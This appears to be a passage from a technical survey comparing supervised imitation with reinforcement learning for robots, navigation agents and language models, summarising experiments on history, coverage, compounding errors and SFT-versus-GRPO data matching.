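If the expert always responds in the same way, this task has only 2L different demonstrations, one for each combination of destination and the step at which it appears. With L = 50, there are 100, and a few hundred recordings would include most of them. More recordings would then mostly repeat runs already in the training data. They would still lack the histories that follow the agent's own small errors, because the expert never produces them. That would explain why more demonstrations stopped helping here but not with the mugs, where people made varied and imperfect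 recordings.

Some of the harm from extra frames is to execution rather than memory. Dashora and colleagues sorted the failures in their simulated tasks into memory failures and execution failures, in which the robot chose the right action but carried it out badly. In a task that required remembering which drawer held a cube, half the failures with plain history were execution failures, often because the robot chose the right drawer but narrowly missed the handle. With key frames, all the failures were execution failures. Their own method, which compresses the history into a short list of numbers, succeeded in 91.5% of trials across four tasks, compared with 66.8% for key frames.

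### Clearing a navigator's history

*MOON* (2026) measured the effect of visual history before and after a mistake. It used four vision-language models that follow written directions through a simulated building by moving forward 25 centimetres, turning 15 degrees or stopping. Whenever a model strayed more than two metres from the route, the paper ran it twice from the same spot, once with its full visual history and once with only the instructions and the current view.

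Clearing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% over 915 such moments. When the model was still on the route, clearing the history lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. All four models showed both effects.

Ten or more steps after the mistake, the models succeeded 13.1% of the time with the full history and 26.3% with none. Misleading frames from the wrong path explain little of this gap, since removing only the frames from after the mistake raised the rate to just 16.3%. A shuffled history, or one from another building, did almost as much harm as the real one. A history made of copies of the current view or random noise did more than half as much.

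The history made the models less likely to turn. At the moment of the mistake, an expert that had just moved forward would continue without turning only 2% of the time. The models did so 48% of the time with their history and 11% without it.

A likely reason is that in expert demonstrations, a navigator with a long history is nearly always on the right path, so the data lack examples of being lost with a long history. They do include examples with an empty history, because every run begins that way. The same reasoning explains why noise can do harm, since it also lengthens the history.

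*MOON* then used GRPO to train a recovery policy, starting from moments when a separate detector judged that the model was lost. In the first round of training, at least one of eight attempts succeeded from 50.8% of these starting points when the history was cleared, and from 22.7% when it was kept. Clearing the history therefore more than doubled the share of groups with a success to learn from, the kind of benefit Yuan and Xie's explanation predicts for RL. But the two training runs ended with similar success rates, so better coverage at the start made learning more efficient but didn't clearly change the outcome.

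On the same task, clearing the history without further training gave an overall success rate of 65.6%. Adding SFT on shortest-path demonstrations lowered it to 62.9%, while GRPO raised it to 69.0%. *MOON* attributes the poor SFT result to an expert that heads straight for a goal the model cannot see. The model then learns to copy moves that its own input does not justify.

### Small errors in continuous actions

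Most of the robot policies above output real numbers, so the main argument for the horizon-free bound doesn't apply to them. That argument limits how often the learner ever chooses a different action from the expert. A policy that outputs joint positions will almost never match the expert exactly, although a model that outputs tokens can. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the simple example of a learner that can estimate a smooth function from n exact samples with an error of about 1/n, but has zero probability of getting the value at a new point exactly right.

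The learner then has to rely on small errors staying small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they may not. Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own runs. They construct problems in which every imitator of a broad, simple type has a shortfall of at least the order of

min{1.05ᴴ·ε, a constant}.

Simple policies are those whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. This growth occurs even though the system is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies out quickly if the policy does nothing.

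The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that does imitate risks making one of the systems unstable, and its small errors then grow at every step. In a simulation of such a system, standard behaviour cloning drifted far off course. Diffusion policies did better, especially when they committed to several actions at a time, but doing nothing eventually outperformed all of these methods.

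Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids this growth in error if the expert keeps the system stable and its demonstrations are spread widely enough over nearby states. Imitation does need coverage here, and a perfectly consistent expert may not provide it. If the system is unstable without control, demonstrations that lack this spread can be useless for long tasks, whatever method the learner uses.

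These are worst cases, so they don't conflict with the flat results in Walker2d. But the horizon-free bound doesn't explain those results either, because the walker's actions are continuous, so the learner can almost never match the expert exactly. Of the two tasks in which length made no difference or helped, only BeamRider fits the theorem properly.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

With discrete actions, a learner that almost never departs from the expert sees histories like those in its training data. Coverage becomes a problem when departures are common. With 200 demonstrations and several camera images in every input, a policy may still depart from the expert in most runs. The horizon-free bound is then larger than the maximum reward, so the poor results with plain history don't contradict it. In the mug task, the policy moves out of the range where departures are this common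 as the data grow.

The bound also requires an input from which the learner can reproduce the expert's choices, which the robots that saw only the current view lacked. In drawer search, the operator decided before each recording which cabinet to start with and whether to work up or down. Hiding such a plan from the learner does no harm if the visible state is Markov, but here it is not, because closed drawers look the same whether or not the robot has already searched them.

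A third assumption is that testing starts from the same range of situations as the demonstrations. Mark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in the marshmallow task. The target bowl always held three marshmallows at the start of a test, but was sometimes empty in the recordings. This prevented the robot from judging its progress by looking into the bowl, but also made the test harder than the one the theorem describes.

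### What carries over to language models

A language model can reproduce a token exactly, so the exponential growth of tiny errors does not carry over to ordinary text. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with discrete actions, compounding errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon. Sudoku also has no close equivalent to narrowly missing a drawer handle. These effects account for some of the harm that extra frames do to robots, so the 41-point gain from key frames is probably a poor estimate of what a language model would gain from a compact state.

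Causal confusion, however, can also occur with discrete actions. It appeared in Atari games with a handful of moves, and the navigators in *MOON* are built on language models. A prompt that lists every past move states the previous action outright, which fully meets one of Wen and colleagues' two conditions for copying. The other condition, that the expert's actions are correlated over time, depends on the task. Pushing a box across the board in Sokoban takes several moves in the same direction, but repeating the last move in Sudoku is never right because the cell is already full.

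If copying matters for language models, dropping the history under SFT should therefore help most in Sokoban. It did in Yuan and Xie's results, where dropping the history raised scores by 9.7 points in Sokoban and 0.7 in Sudoku and lowered them by 6.1 in Futoshiki, averaged over two models. This is only weak evidence, because they tested just two models per puzzle and the results differed widely between them.

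The problem of missing coverage after a mistake also carries over to language models, but a compact state helps only with some mistakes. When a robot fails to grasp a marshmallow, the scene stays almost the same. The robot's raw history no longer matches any demonstration, but its key frames are unchanged, so a policy that sees only key frames is still in a situation the demonstrations cover. A wrong entry in Sudoku permanently changes the board. If the demonstrations contain only correct entries, they cover neither the new board nor the new history, so dropping the history doesn't help. A language model working at a computer terminal will make both kinds of mistake. If it mistypes a command and nothing changes, a compact state returns it to a situation the expert may have demonstrated. But it can learn to recover from deleting the wrong file only through demonstrations of recovery or its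 own practice.

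## Language-model experiments that match the data of the two methods

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" (Chu et al., 2025) argues that RL generalises better than SFT. Comparisons of this kind often give RL many attempts at each problem but SFT only one worked solution, so the difference may partly reflect how much data each method received.

### One solution per problem, or eight

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Under RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem and GRPO scored them. For SFT, they trained it on one correct solution to each problem that a source model could solve within 128 attempts. The two source models were Qwen3-14B, which is larger, and the model they had just trained with RL. They tested the trained models on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others covering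 science, planning, common sense and several languages.

With one solution per problem, SFT did about as well as RL on mathematics. It averaged 51.3 with solutions from the RL-trained model and 50.3 with solutions from Qwen3-14B, compared with 50.9 for RL and 42.7 for the base model. On the general benchmarks, SFT scored 38.7 and 34.9, respectively, compared with 43.8 for RL and 33.8 for the base model.

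Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT data to match what RL had used. When SFT received as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had found, about 39,000 in total, it came close to RL on general reasoning. It caught up with RL when they also added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, for a total of about 138,000 attempts. The table shows the general-reasoning scores by data source.

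| Source of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many attempts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The source of the SFT data matters as much as the amount. Training on roughly nine times as many of Qwen3-14B's solutions added less than two points. SFT matched RL only when most of its data came from a model that RL had already trained. The matched count of 138,000 excludes the 138,000 attempts used to train that model, so the experiment equalises the amount of training data but not the number of attempts needed to obtain it. A second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed a similar but milder pattern, scoring 42.5 with RL, 42.1 with SFT on the RL-trained model's attempts and 39.7 with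 SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. The standard errors of about 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the 44.4 in the table does not establish a lead over RL.

Wrong answers may have helped because the reasoning behind them was often sound. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade the reasoning in 10,000 wrong attempts from each source, and these models judged it correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with new correct ones lowered the score only from 43.7 to 43.4.

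SFT benefited from training on more distinct solutions to the same problems, and longer training does not explain the gain. Three passes over the 39,000 correct solutions take nearly as much computation as one pass over all 138,000 attempts, but gave a lower score on general reasoning. The score also fell when Hou and colleagues kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of the attempts and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same.

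MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for nearly three quarters of RL's original lead over SFT with one solution per problem, whichever source the solutions came from. MMLU-Pro offers ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10%. RL scored 45.7%, but SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, probably because the model often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program expected. On the other ten benchmarks, RL averages 44.7, SFT 43.2 or 41.7 depending on the source, and the base model 37.5. Formatting errors may therefore explain part of SFT's apparent failure to generalise.

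### Rare solution methods

To find out what the extra solutions contributed, Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each one. It identified 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few were common and most were rare. The researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One solution per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, eight per problem covered 132, and the attempts made during RL covered 137.

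A fixed threshold favours large datasets. A method that appears 50 times in one dataset will appear about 400 times in a dataset eight times as large with the same mix of methods. The comparison between 132 and 137 is fairer because those two datasets are about the same size, and the difference is small.

Another experiment gives better evidence that rare methods matter. Hou and colleagues trained a model only on solutions that used the more common methods, which account for 80% of all uses. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 for the model trained on the full mix. It gave 40 correct answers using rare methods, compared with 108 for the full-mix model. On MMLU-Pro+, it gave 21, compared with 84. So a model learns to use rare methods from examples of them and carries them over to other subjects. These counts don't measure how much of the overall score depends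 on such methods.

Hou and colleagues also analysed a one-layer transformer that takes a single training step. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue that can appear in the prompt. In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others become vanishingly rare as K grows. Both methods learn to answer the training questions. The test prompts then contain only one kind of cue, so only one of the K answers is right. Let p be that answer's share of the SFT data for its question:

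- If p ≥ 1/log K, the error of SFT is at most of order 1/K³.
- If p ≤ 1/K, SFT gives the right answer at most half the time.

For RL, the error is at most of order 1/K³ whichever cue appears.

The theorem supports the importance of rare methods, but it does not show that broad data would let SFT match RL on all of them. The shares for a question add up to 1, so at most log K answers can pass the first threshold, which means at most six answers for K = 1,000. The analysis also favors RL because the training step uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, including those that a real model would almost never sample. This removes the difficulty of exploration, which Yuan and Xie's explanation depends on.

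### When the base model writes the examples

That drawback appears clearly in *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. A typical problem asks for the median of the squares of all multiples of 8 between 3 and 51. The base model attempted each training problem 192 times, and SFT used only the correct attempts. GRPO trained on the same problems but drew new attempts from the current model at every step.

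On 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO reached a test accuracy of 77.8%. SFT on the base model's own correct solutions reached 66.9%, no improvement on the base model's 67.3%. GRPO made more attempts than SFT in this comparison (19,200 against 14,016), but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points in two comparisons where both made 19,200. Chaudhry trained each version three times. Only SFT's settings were tuned, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

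For these scores, the model always picked its most probable next token. With random sampling, SFT did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to 51.2%. But a single GRPO run that rewarded the model only for stating a final answer within the length limit, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%. The gain from SFT may therefore come from better formatting.

The SFT data contained relatively few solutions to hard problems, which helps explain the failure. In a mixed set of 100 problems, 34 were hard, meaning that the base model had solved them at most once in eight attempts. Each problem received 192 attempts, but the hard ones supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that Chaudhry kept, or 7.5%. On average, it took about 11 attempts to find each of those solutions, compared with 1.7 for the other problems. Five of the 100 problems produced no correct solution.

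A model that has to find its own SFT solutions therefore faces the same exploration problem as an RL learner at the start of training, and training on the resulting dataset mostly teaches it what it can already do. The scores on hard test problems fit this explanation. The base model scored 29.0%, the SFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

GRPO starts from the same weak model, but it finds more solutions to hard problems as it improves. It also stops learning from problems that it always solves, because eight equal rewards produce no gradient. Chaudhry expected SFT to recover most of the gap if it trained only on problems the base model sometimes solved, but SFT on those problems scored 2.7 points lower than SFT on the full mixed set. The selection removed 20 of the 34 hard problems, and easier problems still supplied most of the solutions. Limiting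 the number of solutions per problem might work better, but Chaudhry did not test this.

Drawing new samples from the improving model helped somewhat. Chaudhry ran three rounds of SFT on the 73 problems, and each round after the first trained on correct attempts from the previous round's model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points between SFT and GRPO. This gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO learning from wrong attempts, drawing new samples 300 times instead of three, using a larger learning rate or using more attempts.

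Chaudhry seems to disagree with Hou and colleagues about whether SFT can match RL, but they used different data. Hou and colleagues' best SFT data came mostly from a model that had finished RL, while Chaudhry's came from a model that had not started RL.

### How close GRPO is to supervised learning

*RL in Name Only* argues that GRPO is close to filtered SFT. Suppose a fraction p of the attempts at a problem succeed. If we ignore length scaling, clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, GRPO raises the log-probability of each correct attempt with weight √((1 − p)/p) and lowers that of each wrong attempt with weight √(p/(1 − p)). When one attempt in eight succeeds, the weights are 2.65 for the success and 0.38 for each failure. The paper replaces these with equal weights and calls the result filtered iterative SFT.

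The table compares the two methods for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the arithmetic game Countdown.

| Training | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Filtered SFT, correct and wrong attempts | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Filtered SFT, correct attempts only | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered SFT, wrong attempts only | 76.0 | 0.0 |

The methods perform similarly on GSM8K, including with larger models. On Countdown, training on correct attempts only, which is the version closest to ordinary SFT, trails GRPO by almost 18 points. The order was reversed for a model with half a billion parameters, which scored 44.0 with correct attempts only and 37.7 with GRPO, so the value of wrong attempts seems to depend on the model.

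Filtered iterative SFT uses a supervised loss, but it draws its attempts from the current model throughout training instead of using the fixed offline trajectories that Yuan and Xie had in mind. Like GRPO, it has to find correct answers by sampling. If the two methods are nearly equivalent, RL's need for coverage must come mainly from generating its own data, since the losses differ so little. The results don't contradict Chaudhry's either, because Chaudhry never tested SFT that draws new samples at every step.

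### Teaching the model in situations it reaches itself

On-policy distillation also trains on situations the current model produces, but a teacher supplies the answers. Nie compared it with SFT and RL on Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The student began an answer, the teacher briefly continued it, and the student learned to predict the continuation. This resembles how DAgger queries an expert.

The target task was GSM8K. Nie measured how much the model forgot with TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers academic subjects. The teachers were two SFT models, one trained mildly and the other damaged by five passes of training at a high learning rate.

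| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| Distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student of the damaged teacher did better than its teacher on all three tests. Nie suggests that the teacher still provided useful guidance in the situations the student reached, even though the teacher's own answers tended to go wrong. The size of the change from the base model doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the teacher and the student had changed by almost the same amount by Nie's measure, which compares the wording of the models' answers. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on the damaged teacher's complete answers, so it can't show whether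 the source of the situations made the difference.

With the undamaged teacher, on-policy distillation did no better than the SFT model that served as its teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues also found no advantage over SFT when the expert came from the student's own base model. These small experiments give little evidence that training on the dataset's situations holds SFT back when the examples suit the model. Training on the student's own situations also does not guarantee good performance. In a version where the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4.0%.

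### Choosing SFT data to prepare for RL

If RL follows SFT, the best SFT model may not be the one with the highest accuracy. Under the coverage principle, success in later training depends on how much probability the model gives to good answers. Ordinary SFT can lower that probability for some good answers because it keeps raising the probability of examples that the model already fits. To counter this, *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each example's loss under the starting model. Each training step then skips the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen the most from that starting value, so the remaining updates go to examples that the model still fits poorly.

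In their theoretical version, training on an answer y to a prompt x stops once

π(y | x) ≥ β·π₀(y | x),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, and the ideal model keeps their ratio but gives no probability to wrong answers. The ideal probabilities are then 0.91 and 0.09. With β = 4, training stops at 0.80 and 0.08, close to the ideal. A single threshold for all answers would push the two towards the same probability. Malladi and colleagues prove that when the ideal model has this form, a well-chosen β gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any single threshold.

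In tests on OLMo-3 7B with four SFT datasets and a range of math and programming benchmarks, TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, while single-attempt accuracy rose in some and fell in others. Some of these models were then trained with GRPO. The table gives TailSFT's advantage over ordinary SFT in percentage points.

| SFT data | Test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
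|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | MBPP+ (programming) | −1.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | −0.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | −2.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

All three programming models started RL with lower single-attempt accuracy than their counterparts and finished with higher accuracy. Of the three, those with a larger lead in Pass@16 before RL also had a larger final gain. These results support the role of model coverage better than the puzzle experiments did, where the success rate before RL did not predict which input format would perform best. However, the puzzle models received different information, while the programming models differ from their counterparts only in their SFT training.

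TailSFT improves coverage most reliably where ordinary SFT has reduced it. Among problems that the base model sometimes solves, Malladi and colleagues estimated how much coverage ordinary SFT had gained on some and lost on others. The losses were larger in 11 combinations. TailSFT improved coverage in ten of these and left it almost unchanged in the other. SFT on narrow data can therefore work well as the last stage of training and still leave RL with too few solutions to learn from.

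### Does RL go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about what RL adds with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions, allowing many attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

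For example, suppose the base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL raises the first rate to 50% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5.5% to 25%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to problems it rarely answered correctly. In GSM8K, 24 of the 25 such problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model already assigned a reasonable probability to the RL models' solutions. They conclude, as the coverage argument predicts, that RL makes a model more reliable within the range of problems it can already solve, while training on a stronger teacher's solutions can extend that range.

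Chaudhry found much the same in October 2026. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems, the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, and the SFT models solved 94.0% to 96.3%. One would expect the SFT models not to outperform the base model, since their examples came from it.

Other results show that the limit isn't absolute. Hou and colleagues cite two replies to Yue and colleagues. In one, Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that RL does extend the model's range if a solution counts only when its reasoning is also correct. In the other, *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that much longer RL training finds strategies that the base model can't reach. In Yuan and Xie's experiments, the Markov version of Qwen3-4B solved 28 of 100 Sokoban test puzzles at least once before RL and 81 after it. The model had learned from puzzles it could solve and applied this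 to ones it previously could not.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over, to find problems just within the model's reach and problems just beyond it. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems of each kind, then ran RL with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

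The models could solve clearly more problems after training on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems per round, followed by RL. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it doesn't show how much RL contributed. The method also needs up to 768 attempts at each problem to decide where to ask for help, so much of the exploration remains, although the model no longer has to solve every problem itself.

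### Training tasks and transfer

The claim that SFT needs less coverage than RL is better supported on the training distribution than on transfer to other tasks. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, SFT on one good solution per problem was enough to match RL on mathematics, where RL had used eight attempts. In Chaudhry's results, the solutions also had to include some for problems that the model couldn't yet solve reliably. On general reasoning, SFT needed about as many distinct attempts as RL, and they had to come from a suitable source. This is consistent with the theory of imitation, whose guarantees apply only when the test situations come from the same distribution as the demonstrations.

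Format may still explain part of the difference in transfer. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO on the 73 problems beat SFT by 10.9 points on the counting task but by only 1.4 points on GSM8K (92.9% against 91.5%). The run that rewarded only the answer's format did at least as well as either on GSM8K, scoring 93.2%.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, also found that RL helped most outside the training subject. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, the model averaged 52.2 on mathematics and 52.4 on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding RL raised these scores to 57.0 and 59.9. Most of the gain outside mathematics came from the science test GPQA, where accuracy rose from 24.6% to 40.6%. GPQA has four options per question, so the SFT model did no better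 than guessing, and an answer-format problem could again be part of the reason for its low score.

Software errors have also made SFT look worse than it is. Limozin and colleagues found two in widely used training programs. One discarded most of each batch's gradient when the optimiser ran on the CPU. The other gave every small group of examples the same weight, however many words it contained. Together they lowered the average SFT score from 54.0 to 48.3, and several published comparisons used baselines with these errors. Hou and colleagues ran SFT with LlamaFactory, which still had the second error in April 2026. In Limozin and colleagues' tests, fixing that error alone raised the score by less than a point, so it could not explain the whole gap in general reasoning. But it may have made SFT's need for extra solutions look slightly larger than it is.
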